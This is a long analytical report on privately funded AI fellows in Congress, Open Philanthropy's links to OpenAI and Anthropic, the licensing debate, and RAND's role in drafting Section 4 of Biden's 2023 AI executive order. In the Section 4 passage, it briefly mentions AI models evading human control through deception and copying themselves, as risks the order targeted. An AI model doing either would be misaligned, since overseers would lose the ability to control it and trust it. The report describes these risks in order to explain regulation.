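Bordelon's second story, on 3 December 2023, was about six AI fellows the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate that October. They worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Banking Committee. Five had PhDs and two had worked for large technology companies. Heinrich and Rounds, two of the three senators working with Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, already had fellows from Horizon.

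AAAS, a scientific society that has run government fellowships for about fifty years, placed more than 270 other scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies in 2023. This group's funding was unusual. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. AAAS said that none of the five companies had paid for its main fellowship programme that year. Google and OpenAI said they had never given to AAAS before.

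The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI on strategy. At a dinner in July he told Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, that the next regular class would not start until September 2024, too late to help Congress with the AI bills it was discussing. Parikh agreed to a special group, and AAAS had it running within about two months. Mundie wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies in question, and put in a small amount of his own money. He said he had acted entirely on his own initiative. OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment.

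Horizon also funded the fellowship, alongside the AI companies. Zwetsloot said it had given $150,000 in "leftover general funds" to help AAAS start the programme, because Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. Horizon was evidently willing to support a programme that the companies also funded. Bordelon did not report the programme's total budget or any agreement between the donors, which limits what can be concluded from the shared funding.

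AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows were placed, and Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in those decisions. Bordelon found no evidence against this. Mundie and the companies did influence whether the programme existed, what it was about and when it began. The Congressional Research Service's *Internships in Congressional Offices* explains that offices do not usually create fellowships. The subjects on which Congress gets free expert help therefore depend a good deal on what outsiders want to pay for, even if outsiders never choose the fellows.

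The Senate's rule should have been a problem for this arrangement. If an AI company had paid one of the fellows directly, a ban on working on issues related to the company's interests would presumably have kept the fellow from working on AI policy, which was the whole purpose of the fellowship. Pooling the money through AAAS made the connection less direct and may also have made it less visible. POGO had found that some earlier fellows listed AAAS as the source of their pay on Senate forms, while others listed the society that sponsored them. A fellow who listed only AAAS would not have disclosed the funding from Microsoft and OpenAI.

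Bordelon wrote that the six fellows were "helping shape" how important members of Congress approached AI. As in October, he did not connect the fellows with any particular provision. They had been in their offices for at most about two months. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said Brown would always stand up to industry, and an aide to Wyden said the senator set his own policy on technology.

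### TechCongress and Eric Schmidt

TechCongress also began with money from the technology industry, and its first backer was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. By late 2023 it had been an independent nonprofit for two years. It refused corporate donations and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. It avoided fellowships on a single technology, and Moore told Bordelon that he saw it as a warning sign when applicants wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. By contrast, Horizon and the new AAAS programme existed to supply specialists in particular technologies.

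The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation was at the other extreme. It described one of its two technology fellows in House offices as "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Both companies said they had not chosen the fellows or their offices. Zach Graves, who ran the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre technology policy group, thought the arrangement was probably legal but almost certainly unethical.

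The executive branch had faced a similar controversy the year before. In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them, Marc Aidinoff, had since become the office's chief of staff. The office's own lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Winters (2022) summarised the report in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on AI.

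Schmidt's case raised a more conventional conflict of interest than Open Philanthropy's grants to fellows. Winters listed Schmidt's investments in several AI companies, including a defence contractor that sold AI to the military. Schmidt had also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend much more on AI research. Critics could therefore name businesses that stood to gain from the policies he supported. The episode also shows that the press was already covering private funding of government AI staff well before Politico wrote about Horizon.

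### Is it a conflict of interest?

Tim Stretton of POGO, who had criticised Open Philanthropy's funding in October, objected to the AAAS programme on the same grounds. He told Bordelon that most people would be worried if Bank of America or Chase paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He considered it a conflict of interest for fellows to work in offices that wrote legislation benefiting the companies or industry that funded them, even indirectly. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said technology companies had long used their money to tilt policy in their favour.

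Stretton's comparison works well for Microsoft and OpenAI, which sold the products Congress was thinking of regulating. It works less well for Open Philanthropy, which made grants and did not sell AI. Determining whether its money helped AI companies anyway requires separate evidence about those companies and the policies they wanted.

The complaint about hidden backers applies to both. Voters cannot judge whether a fellow has a conflict of interest without knowing who pays the fellow, and the House did not require anyone to report it. POGO wanted the House to adopt a reporting rule and both chambers to put the forms online. It called fellowships a valuable resource and did not want to abolish them. In *Congress Still Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, POGO again complained about weak enforcement.

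Defenders of fellowships mostly asked what would happen without them. Moore said staff would call a company, as he had done. He argued that people who understand technology are "firmer checks on special interests" because they can tell when a lobbyist is misleading them. His experience in Waxman's office makes this believable, but he also had a fellowship programme to defend, and neither he nor Bordelon offered evidence that offices with fellows resisted lobbyists more often.

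Kosar and Graves were less enthusiastic. Kosar thought philanthropy was having to step in because of a brain drain from Congress, but he did not think short-term fellows really addressed that problem. Graves called the reliance on fellows "suboptimal", especially when companies paid for people who worked on issues that mattered to those companies. He still thought outside fellowships were the least bad option if Congress would not pay for permanent staff. The aide to Wyden largely agreed and said the senator wanted offices to have more money so that they would need fewer fellows.

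The two sides agreed more than a reader would gather from Bordelon's headline. Both thought Congress would do better to employ its own experts. They disagreed about how much risk to accept in the meantime, and a reporting rule for the House would have reduced that risk while letting every office keep its fellow.

### Fellowships and industry trips in 2026

Congress still depended on outside help in 2026, when it was considering much more ambitious AI legislation. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a nearly 270-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would regulate the largest developers and stop states from passing new AI rules for three years. Graves estimated that a modern equivalent of the OTA would cost close to $100 million a year. That is very little by federal standards, but Kosar told Transformer that voters tend to think Congress already has too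 many staff, so few politicians will argue for more.

Kosar still broadly favoured privately funded fellowships, particularly when they persuaded technical people to stay in government. He also asked why Congress should rely on the private sector for people it could hire itself. The Foundation for American Innovation, which Graves had run in 2023, now had its own AI policy fellowship for people who already worked in Congress or the administration. Training existing staff avoids putting them on an outside payroll, but the organisation could still influence what they learn.

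TechCongress placed its new class in offices of both parties, including those of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Eric Schmitt. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* (2026) lists sixteen people, several of whom had worked for Meta, Google, Intel or Microsoft's GitHub. A programme can refuse companies' donations and still recruit their former employees, and it would have trouble finding enough experts without them.

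Companies also had cheaper ways to reach congressional staff than paying for a fellow. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the aides included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and staff for two chairs of the Democrats' AI task force, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee.

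Obernolte and Trahan published their draft four days after the aides came home. A document that long must have been almost finished before the aides left, so the trip is better evidence that companies had access to people who would handle the bill than that the companies influenced its text.

Another group, the Innovative Future Collective, had fifteen advisers. Twelve were current or recent corporate lobbyists, at least six of them for AI companies. In *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips*, David Moore (2026) found from House and Senate travel disclosures that the group took aides from both chambers to AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. The House therefore publicly records when a company-backed group pays for an aide's few days in London, but under its ethics manual a fellowship's sponsor need only be willing to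 confirm the sponsorship in writing.

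## Did the funding serve the interests of AI companies?

Open Philanthropy had close financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is little evidence that it spent money in Washington to make those companies richer. Some of the policies its grantees supported could have helped the companies anyway. The critics in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described two ways this might happen.

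Deborah Raji worried about licensing. If companies needed the government's permission to work on advanced AI, OpenAI and Anthropic could probably afford to get it, but many of their rivals could not. Critics also feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from rules on privacy, bias and copyright, which would cost AI companies money immediately.

These two arguments are in some tension. Licensing is a heavy form of regulation, so a company that wanted Congress to leave it alone would not want lawmakers frightened enough to adopt it. Licensing would help only a company that expected it to hurt its competitors more.

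### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Politico reported these main ties in October 2023, and all of them were real:

- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Dustin Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior program officer for AI governance and policy, was one of Anthropic's four directors.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He had also been a roommate of her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive.
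- Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors, in September 2023.

The OpenAI grant gave Open Philanthropy influence but no shares. According to the foundation's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), it paid $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined the board of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's staff thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, and they cared more about having a say in its approach to safety than about what the money would pay for. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesperson, told Politico that the grant was "to support work on AI safety". Safety was the main reason for the grant, but OpenAI received the money as general support.

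Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties at the time. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, advised the foundation and lived in the same house as its director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Disclosure did not remove the conflict of interest, because the foundation was still making an unusually large grant to the employer of two of its advisers.

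Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The remaining financial tie in Politico's article was a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, led by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2016. OpenAI and Asana also shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

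Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was a much clearer financial interest. Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led the 2021 investment and that Eric Schmidt had also taken part. Politico did not report how much Moskovitz invested or that he had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board.

In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic stake back into his philanthropy. He and Cari Tuna moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, and Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million that November. Tuna said the move would "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The stake was worth billions by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026.

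The Washington Examiner reported that the stake had gone to Moskovitz's "charity", but Levine would not tell the New York Times which nonprofit held it. The transfer means the couple will not personally profit from selling the shares. The wider conflict remains, because the nonprofit that owns them will have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

Levine told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. That answers only part of the criticism, because a director has legal duties to the company, and Muehlhauser was helping to oversee Anthropic while working on grants for AI policy, which could affect its business. He had left the board by October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) listed six directors and one empty seat.

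Karnofsky's marriage to an Anthropic co-founder is harder to dismiss as a financial conflict of interest, because he would normally gain if the company did well. He later joined Anthropic himself, as Fortune reported in February 2025. Nobody has shown that he used his position at Open Philanthropy to help the company, but of the people on Politico's list he probably had the most to gain personally.

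Matheny's position as a trustee gave him some power over Anthropic but no shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested." The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and its special share pays nothing. RAND said it had reviewed Matheny's role for conflicts. He left the trust in December 2023, and Anthropic said he wanted to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. He was therefore still a trustee when RAND researchers were helping with President Biden's executive order.

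Politico did not mention FTX, a large Anthropic investor linked to effective altruism. Sam Bankman-Fried's company had put $500 million into Anthropic, about four times the total raised in the 2021 round in which Moskovitz took part. FTX's estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay customers.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected mainly to the way the money reached Congress. He told Politico that paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide their connection to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts through a supposedly independent foundation. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy set up Horizon to hide anything, and it had published its role in starting the fellowship. But Senate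 offices would have had to follow several links to connect a Horizon fellow to Anthropic, and few would have had a reason to try.

### The licensing proposals

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework, a short outline rather than a bill. Under it, an independent body would license companies that developed the most capable general-purpose models or used AI for risky purposes such as facial recognition. People would also be able to sue AI companies over breaches of privacy and civil rights.

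RAND's Jeff Alstott had circulated a more detailed plan five months earlier. On 19 April he emailed it to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He wanted Congress to pass licensing rules that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems.

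Alstott told the recipients that the plan was "not a RAND report" and asked them to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said the document was not final. Open Philanthropy had made a large gift to RAND that month. Hiday said the foundation's money had no effect on RAND's recommendations, and Politico found no evidence that anyone at Open Philanthropy had asked for the plan.

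Several people with funding from Open Philanthropy, including Alstott, favoured licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work the foundation had supported with a grant in 2020, also came to advocate it. Raji therefore had good reason to associate the network with licensing.

Congress adopted neither proposal. Biden's executive order required developers of very large models to report to the government but not to get a licence. The debate over licensing continued after the 2023 framework. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and would give the government a say over which systems reach the market.

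### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Raji told Politico that licensing would entrench "existing monopolies" because only some companies could cope with it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who could do risky AI work would favour the companies already in the lead.

Levine argued the opposite, that rules for the most advanced models would create costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage, he said, because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

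Whether Levine or Raji is right depends on the competitor. Suppose a licence costs $20 million. A start-up whose models are too small to need one pays nothing, while OpenAI has to pay, so Levine's argument holds. But a start-up with $100 million that wants to build a model as powerful as OpenAI's must spend a fifth of its money on the licence, while a company with $2 billion spends 1 percent. Raji's argument holds for the second start-up, which is the one that might have threatened OpenAI's lead.

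The details of the rule would also matter. Computing power gets cheaper, so a size limit that covered only a few very large companies in 2023 would cover many more later unless someone kept raising it. A slow or unpredictable licensing office could also harm a new company more than the fee would. Alstott's aim of constraining proliferation implied fewer developers of advanced AI, so less competition would have been part of how his plan worked, even if his only motive was safety.

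Politico reported that "many AI experts" disputed Levine's claim, but it gave no estimate of what a licence would cost or which companies would need one. Levine gave no figures either. Both sides were making predictions about a system that Congress had not designed.

The companies' positions on licensing offer some evidence about who expected to benefit. In 2023, Altman urged Congress to adopt licensing, which fits Raji's argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in a tweet that June because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was the AI company with the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, so his opposition is some evidence against the claim that the foundation's network was promoting licensing on behalf of AI companies. However, a tweet is weak evidence of a company's position, and Anthropic would not comment on the record when Politico asked about its policy goals.

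OpenAI later moved away from licensing. It opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In March 2025 it asked the White House to override state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous". OpenAI may have changed its mind about what would help it, or Altman may have supported licensing in 2023 partly because it was unlikely to pass. Either way, a company that thought licensing would secure its lead would have had good reason to keep asking for it.

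Anthropic has supported more regulation than OpenAI, though usually rules that require companies to disclose information rather than get permission. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the bill's successor, SB 53, which became law and puts its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. SB 53 does not require a licence, but it shows that lawmakers can spare small companies in the way Levine described.

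Anthropic's support for regulation has brought the same accusation from the right. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "regulatory capture" in October 2025. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Dario Amodei rejected the charge. Some opponents of regulation also had money at stake. Bordelon said in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), a Politico newsletter, that venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz were increasingly worried that effective altruists were slowing AI down.

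### Did talk of extinction distract Congress?

Bordelon gave the fullest version of the distraction argument in the same newsletter. He said one easy explanation for the focus on extinction was a "deliberate distraction" by people in the technology industry. Under that explanation, lawmakers worried about the end of civilisation would not get round to the privacy, bias and copyright rules that could hurt AI companies in the short term.

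Bordelon did not produce evidence that anyone had planned this. In the same interview he said that even critics thought "most of these people are true believers" in existential risk. When Schreckinger asked whether the campaign was altruism or ordinary industry lobbying, Bordelon answered that it was not "an either/or". A company might welcome a debate about the distant future for selfish reasons even if the people leading the debate were sincere.

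Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress's short attention span does not depend on a plot, but the record since 2023 supports it only weakly. As the critics feared, Congress did not pass a broad privacy law, but it had been failing to pass one for years before it took an interest in extinction risk. It did not pass a law on extinction risk either. In 2025 it did pass the Take It Down Act, which addresses a present harm by requiring websites to remove intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Blumenthal and Hawley's outline had included both licensing and the right to sue over privacy breaches.

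Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether discussion of existential risk distracts the public from AI's present harms. They ran experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain and published the results in 2025. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern about AI, but we can infer much less from it about congressional committees, which do have a fixed number of hearing days.

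The strongest argument that the funding caused distraction may concern think tanks rather than Congress. Bordelon told Schreckinger that Open Philanthropy gave so much money that policy experts who disagreed with its focus were reluctant to say so publicly. He said the foundation usually set few conditions beyond the subject to be studied, but think tanks then began repeating the same message to one another. He did not name his sources, so it is hard to know how common this was.

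In 2017 Open Philanthropy warned that supplying a large part of an organisation's budget could make the organisation "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". It nevertheless later provided almost all of CSET's funding, though CSET said it had complete discretion over its research.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Tuna said in November 2025 that bias and job disruption deserved attention, but that the foundation would keep most of its AI money for the biggest risks. Researchers who want its funding will therefore tend to study catastrophic risks, whether or not any AI company benefits.

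### Profit, belief and side effects

A desire for profit does not explain this history well. Moskovitz and Tuna helped give $1 million to the Future of Life Institute to reduce AI risk around 2015, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent over two and a half times as much on AI risk as all investors put into Anthropic's 2021 round. That would have been a strange way to raise the value of one investor's share, even though the share was later worth billions.

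Shared belief explains more of the funding than financial interest does. Open Philanthropy supported OpenAI because it expected AI to be both powerful and dangerous, and wanted influence over the people building it. Moskovitz gave the same reason for investing in Anthropic. Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated the foundation, its funders or its grantees. He was probably right about most of them, but belief can bias people too. Someone who trusts the founders of an AI company, and perhaps lives with one of them, may find that company's ideas about regulation more persuasive than a stranger would.

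Other people can also profit from a sincere campaign. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans increased their illegal sales. If licensing had passed, it might have helped OpenAI in this way, whatever Alstott and Matheny intended.

Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a better example, because the government adopted them. The Washington Examiner reported in 2026 that Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the Biden White House, had helped design them, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. The restrictions plausibly helped Anthropic by holding back its Chinese competitors. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The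 newspaper pointed out that donors often support people who already agree with them, so the shared position does not show that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced Buchanan.

By 2026 many people in AI safety openly opposed Anthropic. In November the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The center also accused it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Moskovitz told the New York Times that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing".

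People who say such things are hard to describe as a lobby for Anthropic. Their quarrel with the company does not prove what anyone wanted in 2023, when relations were much friendlier, but it does suggest that many of them cared more about the risk from AI than about the company.

Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor, may soon have a new financial tie to Anthropic. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* called it "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expected it to be one of the two main channels for donations from people who grew rich when Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's employees have said they will give away billions. If much of that money goes to Coefficient Giving, its budget for AI policy will depend partly on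 the share price of a company that AI policy affects.

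## How much of the 2023 executive order came from RAND?

RAND acknowledged that its researchers helped draft part of President Biden's executive order on AI. The reports linked them mainly to Section 4, which dealt with the most powerful AI models, AI-assisted biological attacks and other security risks. Section 4 made up about a quarter of the order, and only some of it resembled what RAND was recommending. But Section 4 also contained the order's most direct requirements for AI companies, so RAND could have written little of the text and still had a large effect on the policy. Only a comparison of RAND's drafts with the White House's would show exactly how much RAND contributed.

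### The recording of RAND's staff meeting

In mid-December 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's report on RAND's role in the order, under the headline "Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order". Bordelon had obtained a recording of an all-staff meeting at RAND that October. According to the Washington Examiner, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told the meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", which he expected from the White House the following week. Biden signed the order on 30 October, which is consistent with that timing.

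"Informed" could mean that an official had read a RAND report or copied a paragraph from one. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a stronger claim in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" before the signing that RAND helped to draft the order. The remark in the Examiner is about analyses rather than drafting, and Matheny made it at an internal meeting.

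Bordelon's article had better evidence of drafting elsewhere. According to Cruz's account of the article, RAND's senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, and some of his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on Section 4 in particular. Cruz strongly opposed the order and quoted only that one word, but RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, acknowledged that RAND staff had played a role in the drafting, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site that summarised the article.

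Hiday defended RAND by saying it had done its normal job of producing "research and analysis on critical topics of the day" and sharing it with policymakers. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quotes this reply and adds that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents". This claim goes further than Cruz's summary, and DailyAI cites no evidence for it apart from Politico's article.

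A RAND employee said at the October meeting that the connection with Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for rigour and objectivity, CryptoRank reported. Schreckinger described a stronger fear among the staff, that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruist ideas into policy. An employee could worry about RAND's reputation without believing its research was slanted. The recording is good evidence that people at RAND were concerned, but neither summary of it gives an example of a finding that the foundation's money had changed.

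The harshest criticism came from an AI researcher whom Bordelon did not name. Liberty Nation, a conservative opinion site, quoted the researcher's complaint that RAND had been the "initial recommender for key provisions" instead of helping the White House carry out its own priorities. The researcher thought this turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation".

The distinction between technical help and influence on the policy itself is useful. If the White House had already decided to make AI companies report on their largest models, and asked RAND how large a model should be to require a report, that would be technical help. If RAND was the first to suggest that companies should report at all, it influenced the policy itself. The label "influence operation" is still unfair, because it usually means covert propaganda, and these were recommendations that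 officials were free to reject.

Cruz complained in his letter that RAND's spokesperson had tried to minimise RAND's work by describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions. If Hiday did say that, he was hardly minimising it, because being the first to recommend a rule can matter much more than writing up a rule that someone else has already chosen.

### What Section 4 required

The main provision of Section 4 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models".

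These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. They also had to be able to perform tasks that seriously threatened security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to perform them. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

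A company with such a model had to tell the government about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters someone would need to copy in order to run the model), and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

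NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, find and exploit flaws in software, use tools to influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

Anyone who acquired, developed or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The Commerce Department could set its own thresholds for all these reports. Until then, the order applied the following ones:

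| What had to be reported | Threshold |
|---|---|
| AI model | More than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations) in training |
| AI model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| Computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second |

A cluster at the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations at full speed. Real training runs are slower than the theoretical maximum and would take longer. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model within a few weeks. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general model threshold, which shows how seriously the White House took the risk of engineered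 diseases.

The reporting requirements gave the government information but no power to block a model's release. A company whose tests found that its model could help a terrorist had to report the result, but the requirements did not prevent it from releasing the model immediately afterward.

Section 4 also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. These companies would have to report foreigners who used their services to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Foreign firms that resold the services would have to check their customers' identities.

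The provisions on synthetic DNA worked less directly. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, and the fear was that someone would order the parts of a dangerous virus. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework that would "encourage" suppliers to screen both orders and customers. Federal agencies that paid for life-science research then had another 180 days to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could still ignore the framework, but it would lose many customers.

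### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) lists the other witnesses as Gregory Allen of the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies and Dewey Murdick, the head of CSET. Two of the three, Alstott and Murdick, worked for organisations with large grants from Open Philanthropy.

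In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued that the government needed to oversee AI hardware, training and release, because nobody could stop a model from spreading once its developer had put the whole model online. He also warned that advances in AI would eventually let one person cause a pandemic that killed millions. His six recommendations followed from these two concerns.

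| Alstott's recommendation | What Section 4 did | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| Make large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) subject to reporting, adequate cybersecurity and identity checks on customers who run very large computations | Required reports on clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, and told the Commerce Department to propose rules on foreign cloud customers | Partly adopted |
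| Require developers of very large models (for example, over 10²⁶ operations) to protect them from theft and leaks | Required developers above 10²⁶ operations to report how they protected their models | Same threshold, weaker duty |
| Require independent safety assessments before, during and after training, with the option of holding back unsafe models | Required developers to report red-team results, and told NIST to write testing guidelines | Mostly left out |
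| Create a safe harbour where companies and agencies could share safety problems | Created an advisory board on AI and critical infrastructure with members from companies, universities and government | Left out |
| Require sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines to check who their customers are | Encouraged suppliers to screen customers, with pressure through research grants | Partly adopted |
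| Require screening of synthetic DNA above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) | Encouraged suppliers to screen sequences, with pressure through research grants and no set length | Partly adopted |

Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six" of these recommendations. That is roughly true of their subjects, since Section 4 dealt with five of them in some form, but it did not adopt any of the six policies in full.

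The differences would have mattered to companies. A developer that kept its most powerful model on a badly protected server would have been breaking a rule under Alstott's second recommendation, whereas the order required the developer to describe the bad protection to the government.

The order followed the third recommendation less closely. Alstott compared the independent assessments he recommended to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and suggested that models that failed could be held back until their developers fixed the problems. Section 4 only required the Department of Homeland Security to study how AI might help someone make weapons of mass destruction and to recommend ways of regulating the models involved.

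A threshold of 10,000 chips, Alstott's example, would also have covered smaller clusters than the order did. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision that was common in training. Ten thousand of them perform about 10¹⁹, a tenth of the order's threshold. The H100 is faster at lower precision, but 10,000 of them would still fall short of the threshold.

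The order also stopped well short of the licensing that Matheny and Alstott had recommended earlier that year. The reporting requirements could have been a step toward licensing, since a government needs to know who is training large models before it can license them.

### What matching text can show about authorship

The closest match between the testimony and the order is the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Alstott proposed it publicly before Biden signed the order, and two people are unlikely to pick the same number entirely by chance. But 10²⁶ is a round number, and Alstott described it as several times larger than any AI system so far, so anyone who wanted a rule that covered only future models might well have chosen the next power of ten.

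Alstott did not mention the order's lower threshold for biological models or its condition about network speed in the testimony. RAND could have supplied both in its private drafts, or officials could have added them.

The timing is also uncertain. The executive order is long, so the White House had probably been working on it for some time by 19 September, and Alstott may already have sent in his ideas. In that case, his testimony to senators repeated advice he had already given the White House. He had also worked in the White House science office and on the National Security Council before he joined RAND, so he and his former colleagues may have developed some of these ideas together.

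Other think tanks were giving similar advice. In July, CNAS sent the White House science office its own recommendations on the most advanced AI, including more sharing of safety information between developers (CNAS, 2023). It said it drew on "the emerging literature of best practices". People who read the same papers will often make the same proposals, and it can be impossible to tell afterwards whose version an official used. CNAS had also received money from Open Philanthropy, so the similarity weakens the case that RAND was the source more than the case that the foundation's grantees had influence.

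Matches in general language are much weaker evidence. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a 2025 article about Matheny, reports that the order mirrored many goals of effective altruism. Its example is the order's statement that enjoying AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks", which almost any government could put in an AI policy.

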